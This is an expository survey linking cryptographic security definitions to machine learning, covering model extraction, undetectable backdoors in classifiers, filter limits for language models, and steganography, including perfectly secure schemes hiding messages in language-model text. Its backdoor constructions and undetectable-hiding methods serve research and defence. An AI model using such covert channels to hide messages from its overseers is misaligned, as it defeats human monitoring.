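A cipher has perfect secrecy if intercepting the encrypted text gives the enemy no information about the message. Suppose an enemy thinks there is a 70% chance that the message is "yes" and a 30% chance that it is "no". With perfect secrecy, those probabilities stay the same after the enemy intercepts the encrypted text.

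The one-time pad has this property. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message. As in the flipping scheme against a jammer, the sender flips each message bit where the key has a 1. If the enemy intercepts 0110, each of the 16 possible four-bit messages would have produced it under exactly one key. All 16 keys are equally likely, so the enemy learns nothing about which message was sent.

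A cipher has perfect secrecy if an intercepted text reveals nothing about the message. This requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. With fewer keys, the enemy could decrypt the text with every key and rule out any message that never appeared. A 1,000-bit message therefore needs a key of at least 1,000 bits, and the next message needs a new one.

If the key is shorter, an attacker can, in principle, work out the message from a long enough intercepted text. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another and has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) points out that the intercepted text XMD could stand for "now", "and" or "the". Shannon estimated that 15 letters still leave many possible messages, but 50 usually leave only one.

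### Limiting the attacker's computation

Diffie and Hellman considered the one-time pad too expensive for most uses and aimed for computational security instead. The intercepted text may contain enough information to determine both the message and the key, but extracting it would take more computation than any attacker can perform. An attacker who tests a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every 128-bit key.

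They also proposed public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the receiver's public key, but only the receiver has the private key that decrypts it. RSA, the best-known early example, is secure only if attackers can't find the two prime factors of a very large number.

Goldwasser and Micali (1984) objected in *Probabilistic Encryption* that a function can be hard to reverse and still leak information about its input. For example, with a suitable number g and large prime p, nobody knows a fast way to find x from the remainder when gˣ is divided by p, but anyone can quickly tell whether x is even. In a card game played over the telephone, a leak like that could reveal the colour of a card.

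They therefore set a stricter standard, semantic security, which adapts perfect secrecy to attackers with limited computing power. Seeing a message's encryption must give such an attacker almost no help in working out anything about the message.

### The indistinguishability game

Nobody could check separately every fact that an attacker might want to learn. Goldwasser and Micali proved that a simpler condition is enough, which cryptographers now usually state as a game between an attacker and a referee:

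1. The referee draws a secret key and tosses a fair coin.
2. The attacker chooses some messages and receives their encryptions.
3. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
4. The referee encrypts m₀ on heads or m₁ on tails, and hands over the result, called the challenge.
5. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, and then guesses how the coin landed.

The two messages must have equal length because an encrypted text usually reveals the message's length. In public-key encryption, the attacker can produce the extra encryptions without the referee's help.

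An attacker who ignores the challenge wins half of the time. The advantage rescales the probability of winning so that pure guessing scores 0 and certain victory scores 1:

advantage = 2 × Pr(attacker wins) − 1.

Bellare's lecture slides define an attacker's advantage as the probability that the attacker answers "m₁" when the challenge contains m₁, minus the probability of the same answer when it contains m₀. If these probabilities are 60% and 50%, the advantage is 0.1. The attacker then wins 55% of games if the two messages are equally likely, and doubling that win rate and subtracting 1 also gives 0.1.

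Even a small advantage matters if the attacker can use it repeatedly. Suppose a sender encrypts the same bit 10,000 times, and an attacker guesses each copy correctly with a probability of 51%, independently of the others. If the attacker then chooses the more common guess, it will be correct with a probability of about 98%.

Cryptographers therefore require every polynomial-time attacker to have a negligible advantage. An attacker runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and the inverse of every other fixed power of n, so 1/2ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not. CS 161's *Symmetric-Key Encryption*, a Berkeley textbook, gives the example of an attacker who wins with probability 1/2 + 1/2¹²⁸, an advantage too small for any practical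 attack.

This definition describes what happens as keys get longer but does not specify a key length. To choose one, cryptographers estimate how much work the best known attacks would take.

### Why encryption has to be random

An attacker can always win this game against a method that encrypts the same message the same way every time. The attacker first asks for an encryption of m₀, then submits m₀ and another message m₁ for the challenge. The coin landed heads if the challenge matches the earlier encryption, and tails if it doesn't. This gives the attacker an advantage of 1 without revealing anything about the key.

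UCSD's *Symmetric encryption* illustrates the practical danger with an election in which every vote is Y or N. An attacker who votes Y and sees the ciphertext of that vote can learn everyone else's vote by comparing their ciphertexts with it.

A secure method therefore needs many possible encryptions of each message and must choose one at random. The receiver can decrypt any of them with the key alone, without knowing the sender's random choices. A private coin is essential here, though it often did little for a sender facing a jammer.

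### A proof by reduction

Goldwasser and Micali's method encrypts one bit at a time. The receiver picks two large primes and publishes their product n, together with a number y chosen so that no square leaves the same remainder as y when divided by either prime. For each bit, the sender picks a random x and sends the remainder after dividing x² by n for a 0, or yx² by n for a 1. The receiver, who knows the primes, can quickly tell whether the bit is 0 or 1.

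For example, if the primes are 7 and 11, then n = 77. With y = 6 and x = 9, the sender encrypts 0 as 4 and 1 as 24. With x = 10, 0 becomes 23 and 1 becomes 61. The method is wasteful because each bit becomes a number about as long as n.

The security proof is a reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attacker into a program that solves a problem assumed to be hard. Here the problem is to distinguish squares modulo n from numbers that are not squares modulo either prime factor of n, without knowing the factors.

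Suppose an attacker can distinguish encryptions of two 100-bit messages with an advantage of 0.1. We can change the first message into the second one bit at a time. The probability that the attacker answers "m₁" changes by 0.1 over at most 100 steps, so it changes by at least 0.001 in one of them. The attacker can therefore distinguish encryptions of two messages that differ in a single bit with an advantage of at least 0.001.

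To find out whether a number z is a square, we encrypt the 99 bits that these messages share, put z in the remaining position, and give the result to the attacker. The result is a valid encryption of one message if z is a square and of the other if it is not, so the attacker's answer provides a little evidence about z. Multiplying z by random squares gives new numbers of the same kind, so we can repeat the test until the evidence is overwhelming.

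If no efficient program can solve the square problem, then no efficient attacker can win the game, even with methods nobody has thought of yet. But this assumption is unproved. It would fail if someone found a fast way to factor n, and a large quantum computer could factor n quickly. Proving security without any such assumption would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem.

### From known plaintext to chosen ciphertext

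A security proof covers only attackers with the kind of access the game allows. Cryptographers call the original message the plaintext and the encrypted version the ciphertext. The table lists the attacks from weakest to strongest.

| Attack | What the attacker gets | How this might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext only | Encrypted messages | The attacker listens to a radio link |
| Known plaintext | Encrypted messages and their originals | A company encrypts a press release and later publishes it |
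| Chosen plaintext | Encryptions of messages the attacker chose | A competitor encrypts the attacker's proposal before sending it to headquarters |
| Chosen ciphertext | Decryptions of chosen texts, but only before the challenge | The attacker borrows a decryption device for a time |
| Adaptively chosen ciphertext | Decryptions of anything except the challenge, before and after seeing it | A server reacts to whatever it receives |

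"Adaptively" here means that each query can depend on the answers to earlier ones. In adaptive attacks on classifiers, the word refers instead to the attacker's knowledge of the defence.

In *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) compared definitions based on the stronger attacks. For each pair, they proved either that every method that meets one definition also meets the other, or that some method meets one and fails the other.

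Goldwasser and Micali proved that their method is secure against chosen plaintexts, given their assumption, but it is not secure against adaptively chosen ciphertexts. An attacker who wants to decrypt 61 can multiply it by the square 4. The remainder after division by 77 is 13, which is a different encryption of the same bit. The rules allow the attacker to have 13 decrypted, which reveals the original bit.

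Rivest's 1991 survey, *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, gives another example, a signature method designed by Michael Rabin. Forging a signature from the public key alone is provably as hard as factoring, but an attacker who can get specially constructed messages signed can work out the factors and break the method completely.

### One bit of feedback per query

Chosen-ciphertext attacks can be realistic even though few people will decrypt messages for an enemy. Bleichenbacher showed in 1998, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, that one bit of information about each decryption can be enough.

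RSA encrypts a message m as c, the remainder when mᵉ is divided by n, where n and e are public. Under the standard that Bleichenbacher attacked, the sender first padded the message so that it started with the bytes 0 and 2. Some servers returned an error if a decrypted text did not have this format.

An attacker who wants to read a ciphertext c chooses a number s and sends the server c × sᵉ, which decrypts to the remainder of m × s, where m is the original message. If the server accepts the format, this remainder must lie in a narrow band, typically about 1/65,000 of the range. The attacker discards the values of m that are inconsistent with this. Once the remaining values form a single interval, the attacker can choose s so that each accepted text cuts the interval roughly in half.

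Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack needs about a million queries when n is 1,024 bits long. The attacker uses almost all of them to find the first few acceptable texts, because a random text passes only about once in 360,000 tries. The roughly 1,000 halvings then take about 11,000 queries.

Removing the error message may not be enough. If a server checks a signature only when the format is correct, its response time reveals the same bit. A later form of padding had a similar weakness in likely implementations. Manger found an attack on it that takes a little over log₂ n queries, or just over 1,000 for an n of this size.

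These attacks recover the message without finding the private key. They also show that short answers do not make a system safe, because an attacker can combine a great many of them. A classifier that returns only a label leaks information in the same way, as does a watermark detector that reports only whether it found a mark.

### Why robust accuracy is a different kind of measure

We can describe evasion as a game too. The referee draws a labelled image, the attacker makes a permitted change, and the attacker wins if the classifier gives the wrong label. Robust accuracy is the share of games that the attacker loses. The strongest standard attacks leave the best CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier with about 74% accuracy, so an attacker using them wins about 26% of games. Untried attacks might succeed more often, whereas a bound on advantage applies to every efficient attacker.

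Researchers cannot simply require the attacker's chance of winning to be negligible, because classifiers make mistakes even without an attacker. If a classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary photographs, an attacker who can choose among 20 of them will find about one that is already mislabeled. Encryption doesn't have this problem, because the receiver can decrypt every message correctly while the attacker still has to guess.

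The winner is also harder to determine than in the encryption game, where the referee knows how the coin landed. In the evasion game, someone has to judge whether an altered picture still shows a stop sign, and limits on the change to each pixel only approximate that judgement.

A cipher's designer can increase security by lengthening the key, since each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key but adds little work for the users. Classifiers have no comparable setting. A larger network may have higher robust accuracy, but nobody knows how to make the attacker's work grow exponentially with the network's size.

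Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) note in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that designers build ciphers mainly to resist attack and neural networks mainly to be accurate.

A robustness certificate covers every attacker, even one with unlimited computation, as perfect secrecy does. The computational version would be a classifier whose adversarial examples exist but take too much computation to find. In 2020, Sanjam Garg and colleagues used digital signatures to construct artificial classification tasks of this kind. Ordinary images, such as photographs of stop signs, don't contain digital signatures, so the method does not apply to them directly.

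### Functions that no efficient program can learn

Diffie and Hellman described codebreaking as system identification, the engineering problem of working out how a system behaves from its inputs and outputs. Engineers usually want systems to be easy to identify, while cryptographers want the opposite.

Rivest called codebreaking and machine learning "sister fields" and listed the parallels between them. The secret key corresponds to the function to be learned. Known plaintexts correspond to randomly chosen labelled examples, and chosen plaintexts to membership queries, in which the learning program picks an input and receives its label. An approximate answer is often good enough in machine learning, but a codebreaker normally wants the exact key.

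These parallels allow cryptographers to prove that some functions are hard to learn. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Assuming that such functions exist, Oded Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali constructed functions that no efficient program can tell from random ones, even if it can choose which inputs to query. A program that learned these functions could predict their values at new inputs. Nobody can predict a random function better than by chance, so the predictions would tell the two apart. From this, Leslie Valiant concluded in 1984 that no efficient program can learn everything that circuits of moderate size can compute.

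Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, extended this to much simpler functions. They assumed that a problem such as reversing RSA, recognising squares modulo n or factoring certain numbers is hard. Anyone with a public key can produce unlimited training examples by encrypting random bits and labelling each ciphertext with its original bit. A program that learned to predict the labels of new ciphertexts would be decrypting them.

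To keep the function simple, Kearns and Valiant added intermediate results to each input. For RSA, these include repeated squares of the ciphertext, which anyone can compute. A short logical formula can do the rest of the decryption. Their theorem also covers small finite automata (machines with a limited number of internal states) and threshold circuits of some fixed depth, which are neural networks with a few layers of on-off units. The theorem applies however the learning program represents what it has learned, and even if its predictions only have to be significantly better than chance.

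Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov then proved, under similar assumptions, that several of these classes remain unlearnable even with membership queries. Because the program can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses, their proof needs an encryption method that resists chosen-ciphertext attacks.

All of these theorems concern the worst case, showing only that some small networks are hard to learn from some sources of data. They are compatible with the success of deep learning because tasks such as labeling photographs do not involve decrypting RSA.

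### Extraction as cryptanalysis

Carlini and colleagues treat model extraction as a chosen-plaintext attack in which the network's weights are the key. The attacker has to recover the weights. Distinguishing the network from a random function gains the attacker nothing, though doing the same to a cipher would count as breaking it.

The attack works on networks with ReLUs. Along a line of inputs, the network's score changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off, where the graph has a kink. Suppose one unit contributes 3 × max(0, 2x₁ − 4x₂ + 1) to the score, and the attacker has found an input at its kink. The slope there changes by 3 × 2 = 6 in the direction of x₁ and by 3 × 4 = 12 in the direction of x₂, so the second weight is twice the first in magnitude. If the attacker increases both inputs at the same rate, the slope changes by 6. It would change by 18 if the weights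 had the same sign, so they must have opposite signs.

From measurements like these, the attacker can work out the weights of every first-layer unit, up to a scale factor that makes no difference and an overall sign that takes more work to find. The attacker can then undo the first layer and move on to the next, much as a codebreaker removes the rounds of a cipher one at a time.

The attack took around three million queries and less than an hour to copy a network with about 100,000 weights, trained to read handwritten digits. The copy's score differed from the original's by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ on any input. Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input and sees the exact score, computed with 64-bit precision.

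Later attacks need less time or less information. In 2024 Isaac Canales-Martínez and colleagues reduced the computing time from exponential to polynomial in the number of units, and extracted a network with about 1.2 million parameters. Others developed attacks that need only the predicted label. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers attackers who do not know the architecture of an image network. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) combines cryptanalytic methods with distillation, in which a copy learns by imitating the original's outputs. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) breaks a method its designers had presented as the first defence against this kind of extraction.

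These successes are consistent with Angluin and Kharitonov's theorem, which guarantees that some networks resist queries but not that an ordinary trained network does. The networks in their proof compute functions that come from a cipher, and they give yes-or-no answers to inputs made of zeros and ones, so there are no slopes to measure.

### Undetectable backdoors

Cryptography can also protect an attacker from a defender with limited computation. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret backdoor key. Anyone with the key can get an application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient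 test can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage.

Their first construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a circuit that reads part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the classifier's answer.

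Without the private key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the circuit makes a difference. Seeing other people's altered applications does not help in making a new one. No efficient attacker can therefore use queries to extract the whole network, because a complete copy would reveal the circuit. A copy made from queries might agree with the original on practically every input and still lack the backdoor. But a bank that can inspect the weights might notice the added circuit.

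The second construction withstands inspection of the weights and the training data, but it applies only to networks in which the first layer has random weights and feeds into cosines, and training adjusts only the last layer. The company follows the training method except that it draws the random weights from a doctored distribution. Adding the backdoor key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the classifier's answer.

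The bank would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to tell doctored weights from honestly trained ones, and cryptographers assume these problems are hard in the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one layer of ReLUs, relying on the assumption that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in random data. These backdoors are easy to copy. In the cosine network, anyone who sees an application before and after the change can get the key by subtracting one from the other.

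This construction limits what certificates can achieve. Every input to the doctored network has an adversarial example nearby, so a correct certifier can never certify the network's output against changes as large as the backdoor needs. If an efficient certifier often succeeded at that size on honest networks of the same kind, it could be used to distinguish them from doctored ones, which the construction makes infeasible. Efficient certifiers must therefore almost always fail at that size on the honest networks too, even if those networks are robust. Networks designed to be easy to certify avoid this problem because they are trained differently.

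The bank could still supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the company used them, although such proofs take much more computation than the training. It could also use randomised smoothing, which works if the bank knows how large the backdoor's changes to an input can be, but a company that knows how much noise the bank adds can plan for larger changes. More training may not help, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that the usual training steps leave it unchanged. In 2025 Goldwasser and other colleagues found ways to remove backdoors from models for certain kinds of task without detecting the backdoors.

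None of this shows that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues thought such backdoors would probably leave detectable traces, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that they lack cryptographic protection.

Similar methods set limits on input filters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some specially constructed language models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will miss some harmful prompts. The proof assumes that some puzzles cannot be solved in less than a set amount of computing time.

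## Undetectability of hidden messages

Anyone who intercepts an encrypted message can tell that somebody is sending secrets, even without being able to read it. Steganography tries to hide the message's existence as well, whereas a watermark's existence can be public. The sender starts with a cover, such as an ordinary photograph, and produces a stego object, which looks like a cover but contains the message.

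Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gives an example in which perfect encryption fails to hide the existence of a message. Every innocent message is a random string of bits with an even number of 1s. The sender encrypts one bit with a one-time pad, puts it in the first position, and adjusts the last bit so that the number of 1s is odd. Nobody without the key can learn the hidden bit, and at most two bits have changed. But anyone who counts the 1s can tell that there is a hidden message.

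### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons described two accomplices locked in separate cells who can communicate only through the warden's agents. The warden lets them write to each other as long as he can read everything, because he hopes to fool one of them with a forged or altered letter. The prisoners accept these terms because they need to plan an escape, but they insist on adding authentication bits that prove who wrote each letter.

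Simmons explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that the prisoners can use those extra bits to carry a secret message, losing one bit of protection against forgery for each hidden bit. If they use 8 of 20 authentication bits this way, the warden's chance of a successful forgery rises from about one in a million to one in 4,096.

Later versions of the problem usually leave out the forgeries. A passive warden only reads the letters and punishes the prisoners if he detects a hidden message. An active warden also changes letters to destroy anything hidden in them, as postal censors did in the Second World War. One censor changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the reply asked whether father was dead or deceased.

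### Cachin's definition

Cachin, who first presented this work in 1998, treated the passive warden's task as a statistical test between two distributions, P_C for covers and P_S for stego objects. A system is ε-secure if the relative entropy between them is at most ε:

D = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)] ≤ ε.

The sum runs over all possible covers x. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, in which case the system is perfectly secure and the warden can only guess.

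This definition limits every possible detector. Suppose the warden never accuses an innocent sender. The set A of objects that he lets pass must then include every possible cover, and his miss rate β is the probability that a stego object falls in A. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

−D = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_S(x) / P_C(x)] ≤ log₂ Σ P_S(x) ≤ log₂ β.

The miss rate is therefore at least 2^(−ε). With ε = 0.1 bit, at least 93% of stego objects escape detection, however much computing power the warden has. If he is willing to accuse one innocent sender in ten, he still misses at least 75%, by Cachin's more general bound.

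The guarantee weakens as the prisoners send more messages. If a hundred independent stego objects each have a relative entropy of 0.1 bit, the total is 10 bits, and the bound then allows a miss rate as low as 0.1%. For a long series, Cachin divides the relative entropy by the number of objects, so ε describes how fast the evidence builds up. A system can be ε-secure in this sense even though the warden will almost certainly detect it eventually.

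One of Cachin's schemes shows how a sender can bring the relative entropy close to zero. Suppose innocent prisoners send postcards of the sea 55% of the time and of mountains 45% of the time. The sender and receiver share a secret coin toss for each card. On heads, the sea means 0 and mountains mean 1, and on tails the meanings are reversed. The warden then sees each kind of card half of the time, and the relative entropy is 0.007 bits per card. It would be zero if innocent prisoners sent the two kinds equally often.

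### Wardens with limited computation

In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn replaced the all-powerful warden with an efficient program, much as cryptographers had done with the codebreaker. The warden may first draw as many innocent covers as it likes. It then submits messages it chooses, receives either stego objects containing them or ordinary covers of the same length, and must tell which it received. The system is secure if every efficient warden's advantage, measured as in the encryption game, is negligible.

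Their simplest construction resembles the postcard scheme. The two parties need a public rule that assigns 0 to half of all innocent letters, weighted by probability, and 1 to the other half. The sender encrypts the message so that it looks like random bits. For each bit, the sender drafts ordinary letters until the rule assigns that bit to one of them, then sends that one. This takes two drafts on average. If the encrypted bits were truly random, the letters would follow exactly the ordinary distribution. A warden who could detect the scheme could therefore distinguish the encryption from random bits.

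Hopper and colleagues conclude that secure steganography exists if and only if one-way functions do, provided the covers are varied enough. But the scheme is slow, because hiding b bits in a single letter takes about 2ᵇ drafts, or about a million for 20 bits. No scheme can avoid this exponential growth if the sender can only draw samples.

A model must limit what an active warden can change, since a warden who replaces every letter with a new one destroys any hidden message. Hopper and colleagues allow only changes of a stated kind, such as altering at most 1% of the bits. The sender and receiver use their key to generate two possible letters for each bit, one meaning 0 and the other meaning 1. The sender sends the one that matches the bit, and the receiver checks which of the two the warden could have turned into the letter that arrived. If an unrelated letter has at most a 10% chance of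 passing this check, sending each bit three times reduces the chance of an error to at most 0.1%.

### The square-root law

Most real systems are imperfect, so the sender has to decide how much to hide. A photograph with four times as many pixels can safely hold only about twice as much hidden data.

Suppose a cover consists of n independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 0.4. The sender overwrites m of them with encrypted bits, which are 1 half of the time. This raises the expected number of 1s by 0.1m, while the number of 1s in innocent covers has a standard deviation of √(0.24n). For n = 10,000, the standard deviation is 49, so 490 hidden bits shift the count by one standard deviation. For n = 40,000, it is 98, and the sender can hide 980 bits for the same shift. A sender who kept using 4.9% of the bits would shift the count by ten standard deviations in a cover of a million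 bits.

A better test than counting would not change this relationship. Filler (2011) shows in *Imperfect Stegosystems* that for small payloads the relative entropy in this model is proportional to m²/n, so it stays constant if m grows like √n. The relative entropy is about 0.72 bits for both covers above, and a warden who never accuses an innocent sender misses at least 61% of the stego objects.

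Ross Anderson suspected in 1996 that the safe rate of hiding "might even tend to zero" as covers grow, and Andrew Ker proved the first square-root law ten years later. Filler proves it for covers in which each pixel depends on the one before. His proof makes three main assumptions:

- The pixels form a Markov chain, meaning that the next pixel depends on earlier ones only through the current one.
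- The embedding changes each pixel independently of the others.
- The system is not perfectly secure.

If the last assumption fails, the safe payload grows in proportion to n. Efficient coding can also help slightly, letting the payload grow like √n log n, because the choice of which pixels to change carries information too.

The positions must also stay secret. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, explains that for the law to hold, the key used to choose the positions must grow at least in proportion to the payload.

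Real photographs seem to follow a similar law, although they are not Markov chains. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity* (2008) tested three embedding methods against four detectors and found close agreement with the law. In one experiment that Filler describes, the payload that kept a detector's error rate constant grew like n^0.53. Spreading a message over many photographs can work better than the law suggests. In one varied collection, the safe payload grew roughly like the number of photographs to the power 0.85, for batches of up to 16,000.

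### Embedding against learned detectors

Analysts train classifiers to detect hidden messages in photographs, using examples with and without them. Filler describes a set of 686 measurements that summarise how differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another. Embedding a message disturbs these patterns, and the classifier learns to recognise the disturbance. Senders respond by scoring each possible change by how easily a detector might pick it up, then choosing the set of changes that encodes the message with the lowest total score. Most changes then fall in textured areas, such as foliage, where pixels are hard to predict.

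In 2010 the organisers of the BOSS (Break Our Steganographic System) contest released a method of this kind, HUGO, and challenged others to find which of 1,000 photographs contained messages. The winners classified 80.3% correctly, using tens of thousands of measurements per image. Some of the test photographs came from a camera missing from the training set, which made the task harder. By the ALASKA II contest in 2020, the leading detectors were deep neural networks that had first learned to recognise everyday objects.

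*Toss that BOSSbase, Alice!* (2016) warns that a standard set of photographs can mislead senders too, because methods tuned on the contest's images may do badly on images from other sources.

Another weakness of always hiding in the most textured areas is that the analyst can look there too. Schöttle and Böhme (2015), in *Game Theory and Adaptive Steganography*, cite measurements in which an analyst could recover more than 98% of the preferred positions from the stego image. They model the contest as a zero-sum game with two pixels, one harder to predict than the other. The sender changes one pixel and the analyst inspects one.

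To illustrate their formulas, suppose the analyst is wrong 40% of the time when inspecting a changed noisy pixel and 25% of the time when inspecting a changed smooth one. An analyst who inspects the unchanged pixel learns nothing and is wrong half the time. The table gives the analyst's error rate under three strategies for the sender.

| How the sender chooses a pixel | Analyst inspects the noisy pixel | Analyst inspects the smooth pixel |
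|---|---|---|
| Always the noisy one | 40% | 50% |
| Either, with equal probability | 45% | 37.5% |
| The noisy one five times out of seven | 42.9% | 42.9% |

The last row is the sender's best mixed strategy. Always choosing the noisy pixel is best only if changes to it are completely undetectable or if the analyst has no idea which pixel is noisier. Schöttle and Böhme restrict the analyst to one pixel to represent limited knowledge of the cover distribution. An analyst who could combine evidence from both pixels would do better.

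*Payload Scaling for Adaptive Steganography* studies how the amount a sender can hide changes with image size when both sides play such best responses. It finds that an extension of the square-root law to adaptive embedding is not accurate enough at realistic image sizes.

### Steganalysis of adversarial examples

In 2018, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues took Goodfellow and colleagues' phrase "accidental steganography" literally. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, they used a method for finding hidden messages to look for adversarial changes in images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

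Their detector predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours, adding half the value of each side neighbour and subtracting a quarter of the value of each corner neighbour. It then averages the differences between actual and predicted values, giving more weight to smooth areas, where prediction is easier. It labels an image adversarial if this average is higher than that of any of the 50,000 training images. This strict threshold produced no false alarms in their tests.

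They attacked two networks published by Mądry and colleagues, one trained normally and the other trained on adversarial examples in which each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of adversarial images that the detector caught.

| Largest change per pixel | Attacks on the normal network | Attacks on the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
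| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 32.0% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

Combining the detector with adversarial training makes sense because the trained network withstands small changes and the detector catches large ones. However, changes just above 0.3 in size exceed the limit used in training, and the detector still misses most of them. Schöttle and colleagues nevertheless report an accuracy of at least 96% for the combination at every size they tried.

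The attack in these tests used full knowledge of the network but ignored the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for changes that also keep the detector's average low. If a single pixel becomes 0.2 brighter, its difference from the predicted value changes by 0.2. But if all nine pixels in a 3 × 3 block become 0.2 brighter, the prediction for the middle one also rises by 4 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, so the difference does not change. Smooth changes therefore affect these differences mainly at their edges.

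The results already suggest this weakness. Attacks on the adversarially trained network changed neighbouring pixels more uniformly and were much harder to detect, although nobody had designed them to avoid detection. Schöttle and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, and since Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors in 2017, there is little reason to expect this one to survive. MNIST is also an easy case because most of each image is a plain black background on which any disturbance stands out.

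An adaptive attacker would still have a harder task than a sender of hidden messages. The sender can use any changes that encode the message and look natural, while the attacker's changes must also move the image across a particular network's decision boundary.

### When nobody knows the cover distribution

Cachin's definition compares stego objects with a known distribution of covers. He admits that assuming a known distribution is somewhat unrealistic in practice, and that everything depends on how accurately the model describes real data. By his definition, a one-time pad perfectly hides a message among random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

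Nobody knows the probability distribution of photographs. A grey-scale image of 512 by 512 pixels can take about 10^631,000 different values, and any collection of photographs contains only a tiny fraction of them. Filler cites Rainer Böhme's argument that the distribution may be unknowable even in principle, since photographs record the real world. A sender can at best learn patterns from a finite sample and avoid disturbing them. The warden does not know the distribution either, which is one reason imperfect systems can still work.

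Hopper and colleagues need only a source of samples, but they assume that the source is perfect. The sender must be able to return to the same point in a conversation and draw an independent continuation as often as necessary. They point out that a person may be unable to do this, because a rejected draft influences the next one, and that a real warden could exploit that influence.

### Covers from generative models

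A generative model can be such a source. A language model writes text by calculating a probability for every possible next word (or part of a word) and drawing one at random. Anyone with the same model and the same preceding text can calculate the same probabilities and draw from them. If the prisoners' ordinary letters came from such a model, both prisoners would know the cover distribution exactly.

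Suppose the model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. We can lay the words along a line from 0 to 1, so that the first covers 0 to 0.5, the second 0.5 to 0.8, and the third 0.8 to 1. The sender and receiver share a secret random number r between 0 and 1. The sender picks the word at r to send a 0, or the word at r + 0.5 to send a 1, wrapping back to 0 after 1. If r = 0.1, a 0 gives the first word and a 1 gives the second, so the receiver can read the bit.

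To the warden, who doesn't know r, every point on the line is equally likely in both cases. Each word therefore appears with exactly its ordinary probability, and the relative entropy is zero. If a pseudorandom generator produces the shared numbers from a short key, the scheme is secure only against wardens with limited computation.

Jinyang Ding and colleagues proposed a scheme based on this idea in 2023. In their scheme, a word that is almost certain carries no information, because both values of the message bit lead to it. In 2025 Yaofei Wang and colleagues published a faster scheme that encodes a block of bits at once and uses later words to resolve any ambiguity left by earlier ones.

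In 2022, Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues described all perfectly secure schemes for hiding encrypted messages in covers. Each is a coupling, which pairs encrypted messages with covers while preserving the distribution of both. The most efficient scheme is the coupling with the lowest joint entropy.

These schemes are perfectly secure, so the square-root law does not apply to them and the payload can grow in proportion to the length of the text. With the probabilities above, a thousand words would carry 1,000 bits by the simple method, and no perfectly secure method could carry more than about 1,485, the total entropy of the choices.

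The receiver has to reproduce the sender's probabilities exactly, and small differences in rounding can make the message unreadable. In 2025, Ruiyi Yan and Yugo Murawaki studied a related problem in which the receiver's software splits the text into different pieces than the sender's model produced.

The proofs also assume that the warden expects text from this model, with the same settings and the same preceding text. A warden who expects letters written by people will compare the text with human writing instead. If the model's writing differs from human writing by only 0.02 bits of relative entropy per word, the difference adds up to 10 bits over a 500-word letter. Cachin's bound then allows a miss rate as low as 0.1%, even though hiding the message made no detectable change to the model's text.

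## Watermark removal by querying the detector

In the 1990s, film companies wanted DVD recorders to refuse discs that carried a copy-protection watermark. Every recorder would then need a watermark detector, so anyone who bought a recorder could submit chosen inputs to the detector and see its answers, which is called oracle access.

### Spread-spectrum marks and the correlation detector

In 1997 Ingemar Cox and colleagues published a scheme that spreads a faint random pattern over many components of a picture, much as a spread-spectrum radio spreads its signal over a wide band. Compression programs discard details that nobody notices, along with any mark hidden in them. In *Method and system for inserting a spread spectrum watermark into multimedia data*, Cox and Shamoon therefore put the mark into perceptually significant components, so that a pirate who damages it also damages the picture.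 In the 1997 experiments, the mark was a list of 1,000 random numbers, each of which typically changed one of the picture's strongest frequency components by about a tenth. The detector still found the mark after the team had printed, photocopied and rescanned the picture.

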